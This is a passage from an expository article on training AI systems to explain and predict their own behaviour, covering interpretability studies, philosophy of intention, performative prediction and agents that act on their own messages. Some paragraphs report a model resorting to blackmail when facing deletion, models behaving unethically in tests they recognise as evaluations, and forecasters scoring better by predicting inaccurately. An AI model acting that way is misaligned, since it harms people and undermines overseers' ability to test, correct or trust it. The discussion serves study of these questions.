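The remaining part is privileged access. The model's descriptions of itself must be more causally consistent with it than any other model's descriptions of it would be, given the same resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. This makes introspection relative, because a model could stop counting as introspective if someone built a better outside explainer, even if the model itself hadn't changed. It also isn't obvious why a person who wants the truth about an agent should care where the description comes from. Li answers mainly that a model that already has the information should need fewer examples to learn to report it. She also uses the comparison as a control, to separate models that draw on their internals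 from models that are good at guessing.

### Training a model to describe its own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainer models to answer three types of question about a target model. In each case, an existing interpretability method supplied the correct answers. (Natural language autoencoders, which a later section describes, translate activations into text and back.)

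In one type of question, the explainer had to describe a feature, which is a direction in the target's activations that responds to a particular kind of input. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a suitable description is "city names". The explainer received the direction itself, inserted where a word would normally go. The features and their descriptions came from public collections, in which a language model had written each description after looking at text that activated the feature.

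The target model was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training, and a judge model rated each description against the feature's existing description. They also tested whole activations. These have no existing descriptions, so a simulator model used the explainer's description to predict where in a text the activation pattern would be strong, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real patterns. All scores are out of 100.

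| Explainer | Features, judge's rating | Whole activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own starting point) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, better of two versions | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

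Training clearly improved the explainers' descriptions of features, and the explainers did more than copy the description of the nearest feature they had seen. The low scores slightly understate how well they did. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had rated zero, they attributed about 27% to plain errors by the explainer and about 44% to faulty reference descriptions.

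The evidence for privileged access is less clear. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but Llama-3-8B, a separately released model with the same architecture and similar training, did just as well. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, Gemma-2-9B itself 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B 34.5. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. They showed this directly with Llama-3.1-70B, which needed an extra layer to translate the target's activations because its own activation vectors are longer. Training that layer beforehand to align the two models' activations raised the judge's rating from 63.9 to 74.1. These results seem to reflect resemblance between models more than privileged access in the strict sense, which requires a model to explain itself better than every other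 model does.

A similar model still needed much less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final rating from the judge, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own.

The other types of question concerned causes. In activation patching, the experimenters ran the target, now Qwen3-8B, on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. The explainer had to predict both. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted both correctly 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%, while Qwen3-8B without the training did so 5.0% of the time. A person could in principle use such an explainer to predict the effect of editing the activations before making the edit.

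In input ablation, the target answered a multiple-choice exam question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen3-8B was right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint mattered in roughly half.

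Qwen3-8B outscored Llama-3.1-8B by about 25 points on hints and 10 on patching. Such a large self-advantage is hard to reconcile with Binder and colleagues' results, which showed none on sycophancy. Qwen3-8B may do well because it can predict which exam questions it can answer, and a model is less likely to follow a hint when it already has a firm answer. Llama-3.1-8B was the only other explainer in these two tests, so a close relative of Qwen3-8B might have done equally well.

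Li and colleagues also kept the target fixed and trained a separate copy to explain it. The copy therefore describes the network it started out as, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. As with the robot that narrates its route, editing the explanation can't change what the target does.

### Rewarding explanations that match the causes of an answer

Two other studies trained models to explain their own answers. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two sizes of Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. The models classified short texts by sentiment or topic, or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

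To make training examples, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its own answer fell:

influence of word w = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text without w)

Doi and colleagues took the word that most influenced the model's answer as the explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the word might be "hate". They used three styles of explanation, in which the model names the word, rewrites the sentence with the word blanked out, or replaces the word so that the answer should flip, as in "I love waking up early". They call these explanations pseudo-faithful because the most influential single word may poorly explain a decision that depended on several words.

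An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit to the text changed the model's answer. For sentiment, the larger model's score rose from 0.140 to 0.255 for naming a word, from 0.110 to 0.204 for blanking it out, and from 0.303 to 0.595 for replacing it. The scores for naming a word are low partly because removing one word often leaves the answer unchanged. Even the training examples scored only about 0.30 for the larger model. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, however, the larger model's score for replacing a word fell from 0.243 to 0.192.

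Training models to name important words generalised best. Models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several, and the larger model, trained on sentiment, improved by 0.072 and 0.044 on the two tasks it hadn't practised. Training models to blank out or replace the word gave no reliable gain on new tasks. There was also some transfer between styles, as a model trained only to name the important word became better at blanking it out or replacing it. This is hard to explain if the model had just learned a format. However, the measure would also rise if training made the model more likely to change its answer when any word was removed.

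In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for what their free-text explanations disclosed. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan was being helpful. The experimenters then change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, the added word must have caused the change, because nothing else is different, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Some insertions were neutral words like this one, and others were hints from the user, such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer.

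The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, so a model couldn't get a high reward by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it. They scored the results by the correlation, across the whole dataset, between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation.

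For comparison, they trained versions only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. On neutral words, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from about zero to 0.537 for Llama3.1-8B, and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen3-8B. But when these versions wrote ordinary explanations, they still tended to leave the influence out or deny it. A model can therefore learn to answer a direct question about an influence correctly but still omit that influence from its explanations.

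Rewarding disclosure worked better on the explanations themselves, with correlations on neutral words of 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If explanations mentioned the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.536 would mean that influence and mention agreed in about 77% of cases. The results for user hints are less reliable because Cheah and colleagues give the same pair of figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both the yes-or-no training and the disclosure training, so one pair may be a mistake.

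The skill hardly carried over between kinds of influence. After training on neutral words, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.178 on user hints. Training on hints didn't help with neutral words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. A short explanation is less likely to contain a false claim but also gives a person less to check or edit.

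### The shifting-label problem

All this training relies on a record of how the model behaves, but the training may change that behaviour. Suppose engineers observe that the delivery robot takes the corridor on 70 trips out of 100, and they train it to report that figure. If the training also changes the number of corridor trips to 50, the robot's report matches the training data but is false. Li lists this among the main obstacles to introspective interpretability.

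We can write the model's behaviour as b(θ), where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The labels describe b(θ₀), the behaviour before training. Training changes θ₀ to θ₁, so the behaviour becomes b(θ₁), but the model's reports still describe b(θ₀). The reports are accurate only if the behaviour they cover stayed the same, or if repeated rounds of labelling and training bring report and behaviour into agreement, which is not guaranteed.

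Li sees three ways to handle labels that go out of date as the model changes. Developers can produce new labels continuously, which is expensive, refresh them from time to time, or keep the old ones and hope that the behaviour doesn't change much. Training a separate copy, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the problem because the model it describes never changes.

Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions changed the model's answers once, before training, and did not update the labels afterwards. They warn that some of their gains may come from the model's decisions drifting towards those labels, but they did not measure the drift. If it occurred, the explanations would have become more faithful partly because the model's behaviour had changed to match them. Their accounts also differ on whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the ones recorded before training. If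 it used the recorded ones, a high score could reflect how well the explanations match the model's earlier behaviour, not its current behaviour.

Doi and colleagues tested the trained models against their current answers, which is the right comparison, and mixed in some of the original training data to preserve the models' other abilities. They report no significant drop in accuracy on the classification tasks, but the accuracy of one trained version of the larger model fell from 0.815 to 0.597 on news topics. That model must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the texts, and the labels had explained its old answers.

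Blandfort and Pawar looked for the shift directly by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour and then measuring the behaviour again. The models had learned to predict themselves on the material they practised, but their behaviour had also changed, so a prediction could be accurate about the earlier model and wrong about the current one. The improvement was narrow. Training on rates improved their reports of rates but not their predictions from the exact test questions, and training on single prompts didn't help them predict their broader tendencies.

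Developers can also do the reverse and train the behaviour to fit the description, as in the preference training that makes models follow edited checklists. Li and colleagues suggest this for descriptions that are wrong about the model but right about how it should behave. The description is then a training target, so it doesn't have to be accurate at the start.

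## Whether a prediction of one's own action is a forecast or an intention

Once developers train a model's behaviour to fit its description, the description works less like a report and more like an instruction. A single sentence can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's screen shows "I will take the corridor." Changing "corridor" to "lift" changes the route if the sentence works as an intention, but if it is only a forecast, the edit makes it false and the robot still takes the corridor.

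### A list that records and a list that directs

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe examined this ambiguity in people. She used "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys.

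A man's shopping list and a detective's list of what he buys may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the shopping list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

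Anscombe adds that the shopping list has the same relation to the purchases whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. Similarly, a robot that uses its screen as a shopping list can follow a sentence that a person typed there, but no edit will redirect a robot whose screen is only a detective's list. The maps that researchers decoded from the Sokoban agent were a detective's list. The activations behind the maps worked more like a shopping list, because changing those activations often changed the agent's route.

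Training a model to predict its own behavior, as Binder and colleagues did, makes its forecasts more accurate but gives it no reason to act on them.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

A sentence could also be both a forecast and an intention. The philosopher David Velleman holds that an intention is a belief about one's own action that makes itself true. On his account, people want to know what they are doing, which inclines them to do what they expect to do. A diner who believes she will have the salad therefore orders it, which makes her belief true.

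Velleman also requires that the belief arise from a desire for it to come true. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, explains why with the case of an insomniac whose belief that he won't fall asleep keeps him awake. His prediction makes itself true, and he may even realise this, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

The main objection is that Velleman's account lets people believe whatever they like. Before the diner decides, she has no more evidence that she will have the salad than that she will have the soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) recounts Paul Grice's earlier complaint that such beliefs would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Velleman replies that people may form a belief without prior evidence if they know that, once they have formed it, it will be true and they will have enough evidence for it. The diner may expect either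 dish because she will get whichever one she says.

A review of Velleman's book, *Practical Reflection* (1992), rejects this reply, arguing that the diner must form her belief before anything can justify it, even if the justification arrives in the same instant. Rae Langton doubted that people can form beliefs this way. Holton explains her worry with the example of a box that contains a card of whatever colour you believe it to be. Knowing this doesn't seem to help you form a belief about the colour.

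Unlike the person with the box, the diner may have a reason for her belief, such as liking salad. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, build their account on this difference. They agree that intentions are beliefs, but they think such a belief rests on what makes the action worthwhile rather than on evidence that it will happen. They use Anscombe's example of saying "I am going to fail this exam." A student who hasn't studied may say this as a forecast, while a student who means to fail, perhaps to impress someone, would be expressing an intention.

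Marušić and Schwenkler point out that the same consideration can support either kind of belief. One student might predict failure because the exam is hard, and another might decide to fail for that reason, to prove a point. The robot's "because the lift is slow" is ambiguous in the same way. The robot's choice may depend on the lift being slow, or the robot may have learned that it usually avoids slow lifts and be using the slowness only as evidence to predict its choice. In the second case, editing the reason might change the prediction without changing the route.

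Michael Bratman raised a different difficulty for Velleman, which he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general tendency to do what they expect to do, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel as much pressure to trip as someone who intends to order a salad feels to order it. People don't seem to feel equal pressure in the two cases.

### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Let p be the probability, as stated by the robot, that it will take the lift. Let f(p) be the actual probability once it has made the statement:

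f(p) = a + s·p

Here, s is how strongly the statement influences the action, and a is the probability that the robot takes the lift if it states that probability as zero. A statement is accurate when f(p) = p. If s is less than 1, this happens only at p = a / (1 − s).

With a = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the accurate statement is 0.4. If a person edits it to 0.9, the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. The edit has raised the probability by 0.25, half of what the person asked for, and has made the statement inaccurate. Two other robots could make the same original statement with the same accuracy:

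| a | s | Accurate statement | Actual probability after an edit to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | any value | 0.9 |

Each robot stated a 0.4 chance of taking the lift and took it on 40% of its trips, so someone who saw only this couldn't tell the robots apart. The robot with s = 0 is a pure forecaster, so its statement can be accurate even though editing it doesn't change what the robot does.

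With s = 1 and a = 0, every statement comes true. The diner is in this position, and Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes the odd consequence that a person can be right whichever of several incompatible claims she affirms. We can't tell from such a robot's perfect accuracy what it would otherwise have done. It may have been heading for the corridor until the word "lift" appeared on its screen.

Measuring s takes at least two different statements made in otherwise identical conditions. For the robot in the middle row, changing the stated probability from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the actual probability from 0.4 to 0.65, so s = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. An experimenter would have to test a blank screen separately, because a describes what the robot does when it states a probability of zero, which isn't the same as stating nothing.

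### Rewarding predictions that affect their own outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it can change what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula for how the prediction affects the chance of a run, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Editing the prediction from 10% to 90% would therefore make a run far more likely, and the prediction would still be accurate.

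Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether rewards for accuracy still work in such cases. A scoring rule awards points based on the stated probabilities and the actual outcome. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome maximizes its expected score only by stating its true belief.

Their first result is that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any prediction p* that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some f for which p* is the only accurate prediction but another prediction earns a higher expected score. This holds even if f must be such that a change in the prediction always causes a smaller change in the outcome. A forecaster who knows how its predictions affect events can therefore gain by being inaccurate.

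The illustration above is such a case. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster receives twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its stated probabilities. If the robot with a = 0.2 and s = 0.5 states a probability p of taking the lift, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.2p. The accurate statement, 0.4, scores 0.52, but a statement of zero scores 0.6. The robot scores best by stating that it will never take the lift, though it then takes it on one trip in five. Stating zero makes its behaviour more predictable, which raises its score by more than the error lowers it.

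The logarithmic score gives a milder version of the same problem. The statement that scores best is about 0.18, although the robot will take the lift about 29% of the time. The logarithmic score is the negative of the loss that developers use to train language models to predict text.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that this is the usual situation. If f is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring prediction is almost surely inaccurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best prediction's probabilities and the actual ones was 0.10 on average.

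When there are only two outcomes and the prediction's influence on them has a known limit, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for the same error then becomes enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. With three outcomes, such as corridor, lift and stairs, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

A different training procedure avoids the bad incentive. Developers can observe how often each outcome occurs, hold those figures fixed while they fit the prediction to them, and then observe again. If the robot first states 0.9, its next statements are 0.65, 0.525 and 0.4625, approaching 0.4. Developers do much the same when they refresh the labels for a model whose behaviour has shifted. For the robot with s = 1 and a = 0, however, the observed frequency would be 0.9 in every round, so the final statement would be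 accurate but would depend entirely on where training began.

### Language models that continue their own text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's predictions determine what comes next when it generates text, but they couldn't affect what came next during most of its early training, because it was predicting text that people had already written.

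For a single token, this resembles the case with s = 1 and a = 0. If the model gives "lift" a probability of 0.7 and the software samples without adjusting the probabilities, "lift" will appear 70% of the time, and the same holds for any other probability.

A statement about a later action lies between the extremes. Once the model has written "I will take the lift", the sentence is part of the context for everything it writes afterwards, including the command that moves the robot. In the text that models learn from, people often do what they have announced, so the sentence should make the matching command more likely. But the context also includes the delivery order and the rest of the conversation, which may outweigh the sentence. If a person changes "lift" to "corridor" before the model continues, the model works from the edited text, but how far its action follows the edit has to be tested.

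The answer also depends on whether the prediction is in the model's context when it acts. In the self-prediction tests described earlier, it wasn't, so s was zero by design. Those results don't show how a model would respond if it could see its own prediction or an edited one.

### Are such models self-predictors?

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, argues that language models are best understood as systems that predict themselves and thereby act. When software turns a model's output into actions, the results return as new input, so the model has to predict a world that includes its own behaviour. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads to grabbing the glass. A goal is an expected outcome that depends on the predictor's actions. This includes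 "I will be hydrated" but excludes "The sun will rise", which happens whatever the predictor does.

This definition is close to requiring that s be greater than zero. But rain is also more likely when a good forecaster believes it will rain, although the belief doesn't cause the rain. The essay therefore adds that the belief must have its effect through whatever mechanism moves the agent. Even then, the insomniac's belief seems to count as an action. The essay's partial formal treatment also tries to separate actions from their consequences, but the essay acknowledges that a full mathematical model is still missing.

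The essay's main example comes from tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often identified scenarios as artificial, yet still behaved unethically in about a quarter of the cases it took to be evaluations. In one scenario, an AI facing deletion had material for blackmail, and Gemini wrote that the situation "perfectly fits the scenario". According to the essay, the model was continuing the most coherent story and had no stable preference for or against blackmail. But a model with such preferences could behave the same way if it treated what happens in a test as unimportant. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the model's stated view of the situation and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

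The essay also cites an experiment that comes closer to such a test. Researchers gave a model a goal and a choice between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the model's identity in its instructions affected its choice about as much as changing the goal did. This is evidence that such a description can direct behaviour. But the researchers wrote the description, so it was like the list that the man's wife gave him. The result doesn't show that descriptions the model writes for itself have the same effect.

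On the opposing view, the model is predicting a character's action rather than its own. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an online essay from the GPT-4 period, considers how to build systems that people can still correct or shut down. It argues that a model can predict the words of a character who pursues a goal without having that goal itself, much as a novelist can write a murderer's plans. "I will take the lift" would then be a forecast about a character in the text. The character can also change as the text grows, because each output affects the next. Editing the sentence might change which character the model continues, which could change more than the choice of route.

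That argument concerns an idealised predictor with no aim beyond the next token. The essay assumes that the model doesn't choose among self-fulfilling predictions to bring about a later result, which is the possibility at issue here. It also notes that models in use have usually had further training, and that this made GPT-4's stated probabilities less reliable on an exam. When developers reward a model for finishing tasks, the training favours tokens that lead to success, whether or not they were the likeliest continuation. The model's probabilities then describe a policy more than a forecast of text, so calling it a predictor explains less about why it acts as it does.

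Neither essay rules out Bratman's problem of promiscuity, which may be more serious for language models than for people. A model's context contains its stated intentions and its stated expectations in the same form. Writing "I will open the wrong file" could make that mistake more likely even if the sentence was only a warning, because a story in which someone predicts a mistake often goes on to include it. A person who adds a note about a likely error to the model's explanation might therefore help cause the error.

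## Training an agent to act on its own explanation

A language model reads what it has already written, so edits to that text can affect what it does next. Most other learned agents have no such route from text to behaviour unless their developers build one. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) proposed building one. Their project, EQUAS, part of a US defence research programme on explainable AI, had found that explanations people could only look at helped them a little. They reasoned that an agent that predicts its own behaviour is, in a sense, already planning. If the agent can also explain its prediction, and developers let people edit the explanation and have the agent act on the edits, people can change both the plan and the reasons for it.

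EQUAS includes two small tests of this idea. In the first, an agent received written instructions for walking through a photorealistic model of a building. For each instruction, people saw the agent's five top-rated routes and picked the one that fitted best. On a measure of how closely a route follows the instruction, the agent's own choices scored 60.2% and people's choices scored 69.0%. Always picking the best of the five would have scored 84.6%. People could choose among finished plans but couldn't change them.

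In the second test, users could make a change to a system that had learned to recognise a new kind of object, such as a type of aircraft, from a single picture. The system offered five features, and the user picked one that should count heavily against a match. Users picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random picks, but the system also applied their bad picks, which did so much damage that the detector's F1 score changed by only 0.006 on average.

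Two more complete designs appeared at about the same time. One keeps a planner with written rules and learns only the numbers that go into it. The other trains a whole network to use its own messages.

### Explaining a route through an unfamiliar building

*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) uses a simulated robot that has to reach a given point in a building it has never seen. Its map covers only the floor its sensors have reached. Each place where known floor meets unknown space is an option to explore, which Stein calls a subgoal, such as an open classroom door or the far end of a visible hallway.

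For each subgoal, a neural network takes a panoramic picture from the moment the boundary first appeared, along with the positions of the goal and the boundary relative to that picture. It estimates three quantities:

- P_S, the probability that exploring there leads to the goal
- R_S, the expected cost of the rest of the trip if it does
- R_E, the expected cost of exploring there if it turns out to be a dead end

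The planner combines them into an expected cost for each subgoal:

Q = D + P_S · R_S + (1 − P_S) · (R_E + Q_next)

D is the distance to the subgoal through known space, and Q_next is the expected cost of the best remaining plan after a dead end. The planner calculates Q_next by applying the same formula to the remaining subgoals, so its plan is an order in which to explore them. The robot heads for the subgoal with the lowest Q and recalculates at every step as its map grows.

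In a plain-language article with the same title, Stein gives the example of a goal about 100 metres to the left, with a classroom and a hallway to choose from. Most people would take the hallway, since classrooms are usually dead ends. With some invented figures, in metres, a badly trained robot might see it like this:

| | D | P_S | R_S | R_E | Q_next | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
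| Classroom | 10 | 0.90 | 100 | 20 | 130 | 115 |
| Hallway | 20 | 0.75 | 100 | 60 | 140 | 145 |

When a person asks why it entered the classroom rather than the hallway, Stein's robot explains how its estimates would have had to differ for it to choose the hallway. It would be true but useless to answer that the classroom had a lower expected cost.

If the other figures stay fixed, the classroom costs 160 − 50·P_S and the hallway 220 − 100·P_S. Lowering the classroom's probability below 0.3 would be enough to change the choice. Raising the hallway's probability would not be enough by itself, because even at certainty the hallway would cost 120. A combination also works, such as 0.6 for the classroom and slightly more than 0.9 for the hallway. (In the full calculation Q_next would change as well.)

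Since many combinations would do, the robot needs a way to settle on one. Stein used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which makes many small adjustments to a network's weights, each in a direction that reduces some chosen quantity. The quantity here is

ΔQ = Q(the person's choice) − Q(the robot's choice)

ΔQ is positive while the robot prefers its own choice. When ΔQ falls to zero, the adjustments stop, and the explanation consists of the differences between the old and new estimates.

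A robot with a dozen subgoals has 36 estimates, too many to read out. The procedure therefore ranks them by how much each contributes to the change in ΔQ during one small step, and uses only the top few to make the adjustments. A simple grammar turns those changes into sentences. One poorly trained robot in a maze ignored the green floor tiles that marked the way to the goal. It explained that it would have followed them if it had estimated its own passage's chance of leading to the goal at 36% instead of 98%, and the green passage's at 94% instead of 86%. It also listed small changes to the two travel costs.

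One network produces all the estimates, so adjusting its weights to change the reported ones also shifts the unreported ones. Stein argues that the explanation is still accurate, because the agent would make the new choice if the network were adjusted until the reported estimates had changed by the stated amounts.

### Training and correcting the robot with the same procedure

Stein also used explanations to train the network. First, a planner without any learning made 1,000 trips in each environment, while an oracle, a program that could see the whole map, recorded at every step which subgoal lay on the shortest path. For each record, training then took a single step of the explanation procedure, as if someone had asked why the robot hadn't made the oracle's choice. Stein reasoned that a robot couldn't learn to navigate from explanations that left out what mattered, so its performance would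 indicate how good the explanations were.

The baseline planner, which does not learn, treats all unseen space as empty and takes what appears to be the shortest route to the goal. Stein compared it with three learned planners over 1,000 new trips in each of two environments, the maze and a set of large maps based on real university floor plans.

| Planner | Maze, average distance | Maze, improvement | University, average distance | University, improvement |
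|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through explanations, all estimates | 14.94 | 23.2% | 43.52 | 6.8% |
| Trained through explanations, top four estimates | 14.94 | 23.2% | 42.46 | 9.1% |
| Learned without explanations | 19.17 | 1.3% | 44.34 | 5.1% |
| Baseline without learning | 19.45 | – | 46.70 | – |

The maze results overstate the method's benefit. All the learned planners also trained on labels that recorded whether each subgoal led to the goal, and in the maze those labels were enough for good performance. Stein reduced the labels' weight in the maze by a factor of 40 so that the effect of the explanations would show. The university buildings give a fairer comparison, 9.1% against 5.1%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

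A robot can also navigate well with inaccurate estimates. Stein warns that the network may learn artificially high probabilities, because these keep the robot from passing over possible routes. An explanation that calls a passage "98% likely" to lead to the goal would then accurately report the planner's estimate, but passages with that rating might lead there much less often.

The same procedure can correct the robot during a trip. Someone spots a bad decision, asks for an explanation and accepts the proposed changes, and the robot uses the adjusted network for the rest of the trip. Stein tested this on 50 university trips, making one correction in each. He picked the trips on which the robot had done worst compared with the baseline, and corrected it at the start of its longest stretch of disagreement with the oracle, which also supplied the right choice. A person correcting the robot during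 a trip would not know how the trip would end, how the baseline would have done, or what was in the unseen part of the building.

Even with that help, the results were mixed:

| On the 50 selected trips | Average distance | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Robot without correction | 124.24 | – |
| Corrected, top four estimates | 93.77 | 37 of 50 |
| Corrected, all estimates | 92.81 | 43 of 50 |
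| Baseline without learning | 85.05 | – |

The corrections cut the distance by about a quarter, but the robot still did worse than the baseline on these trips, which Stein had selected because the baseline did better on them. In some failures, the adjustments became too small to change the choice. In others, the adjusted network produced an impossible value, such as a negative cost, which would be a reason to reject the explanation.

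Stein reports that the average cost over all the university trips was 12.7% below the baseline after the corrections. That figure seems to be the sum of the original 9.1% saving and a further 3.6%, but the 3.6% is relative to the learned planner's cost. The published averages give a total saving of about 12.3%.

No people took part in the experiment. It shows that the explanation procedure can usually correct the robot's behaviour when given the right choice. Whether people could tell from an explanation that a correction was needed is still open, and Stein left it to future work.

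The person in this design only names the choice they would have preferred, then accepts or refuses the changes to the estimates that the procedure works out. A more direct edit would be to overwrite an estimate. Typing 0.2 for the classroom would certainly change its cost in the planner, which uses that number, but the robot's estimate for the next classroom would be just as optimistic. Adjusting the network could improve the estimates for other classrooms too, but it could also spoil estimates that were fine before.

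The planner assumes that a building has no loops and that exploring past a boundary reveals everything in that branch. Where either assumption is false, both the navigation and the explanations may be poor. The explanations also include the network's estimates but not the reasons for them, so a person can't learn from them why the network rated a classroom at 90%.

### Why an agent ignores its own message

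Stein's planner always uses the estimates because a person wrote them into its formula. A network that learns everything from reward isn't guaranteed to use such estimates, and Roy and colleagues address this problem with a method they call Causal Self-Talk.

They began with an ordinary agent that has a memory, m_t, at each time step t. The agent combines its memory with its next observation, x_{t+1}, to get its next memory, and chooses its action from that:

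m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t)

A decoder then turns the memory into a readable message, z_t. A plain decoder can't be causally faithful because the message doesn't appear in the formula.

The obvious repair is to feed the message back in:

m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t)

This lets an edit affect the behaviour, but it barely helps. The decoder produces z_t from m_t, so the message only repeats what is already in the agent's memory, usually in less detail. It can also be a worse guide than the memory, because the decoder picks each message at random according to its probabilities. Training rewards the agent for good results, which it can get by using its memory and ignoring the message. If the delivery robot has just seen an "out of order" sign on the lift, reading the same thing on its own screen gives it no new information.

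Roy and colleagues describe this as a conversation in which the speaker and the listener are identical. Their solution is to make the listener forget. At some point they replace the agent's memory with the memory it had at an earlier time, t′, but leave the current message in place:

m_{t+1}^(t←t′) = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_{t′})

The agent has now lost everything it learned between t′ and t, except for what the message contains and what it can see at that moment. If the delivery robot lost its memory of the sign this way, the screen would be its only warning until it reached the lift again. An agent that reads its messages can carry on after a reset instead of starting over, which is an advantage that training can reinforce.

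The method also needs a standard for what the agent should do after a reset. Roy and colleagues tried three.

In CST-RL (for reinforcement learning), the reset happens during live play. The agent must keep acting with its old memory and the new message, and training rewards it as usual, with no additional loss needed. If the reset always goes back to the start of the episode, this amounts to erasing the whole memory at random moments.

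In CST-MR (for memory reconstruction), the message should let the old memory recover the one that the agent would otherwise have had:

L_MR = ‖ m_{t+1}^(t←t′) − m_{t+1} ‖²

This is the squared distance between the two memories, which training minimizes. The resets happen only in recordings of earlier play, so the agent never acts in the environment with a damaged memory.

CST-PD (for policy distillation) also uses recordings, but it compares behaviour instead of memories. Let π be the agent's probabilities for its possible actions, and π^(t←t′) the probabilities it would have after a reset. The loss adds up the differences over the steps that follow:

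L_PD = Σ_{Δt>0} γ(Δt) · KL( π_{t+Δt} ‖ π_{t+Δt}^(t←t′) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. The factor γ sets how much later steps count. In the experiments it was 1 for every step up to a cut-off.

Each standard favours a different kind of message. CST-RL favours messages that help a forgetful agent earn reward. CST-PD favours messages that make a forgetful agent behave as it would have if it had remembered. CST-MR is the strictest, because the agent's entire memory must be recoverable from the message, including the parts that don't affect what the agent does.

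### The duck experiments

Roy and colleagues tested all three in DaxDucks, a simulated search task with a central room and four outer rooms that each hold one duck. The ducks look identical, but each has a different tag, "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork", which the agent can read only by entering the room and facing the duck. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent gets a reward if it touched the right one. The agent then returns to the centre for a new instruction.

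Between trials, there is a 10% chance that the tags change places, so an agent does well by remembering where it saw each tag and noticing when that memory is out of date. Trained agents earned a total reward of about 200 per 5,000-step episode, or roughly one correct duck every 25 steps.

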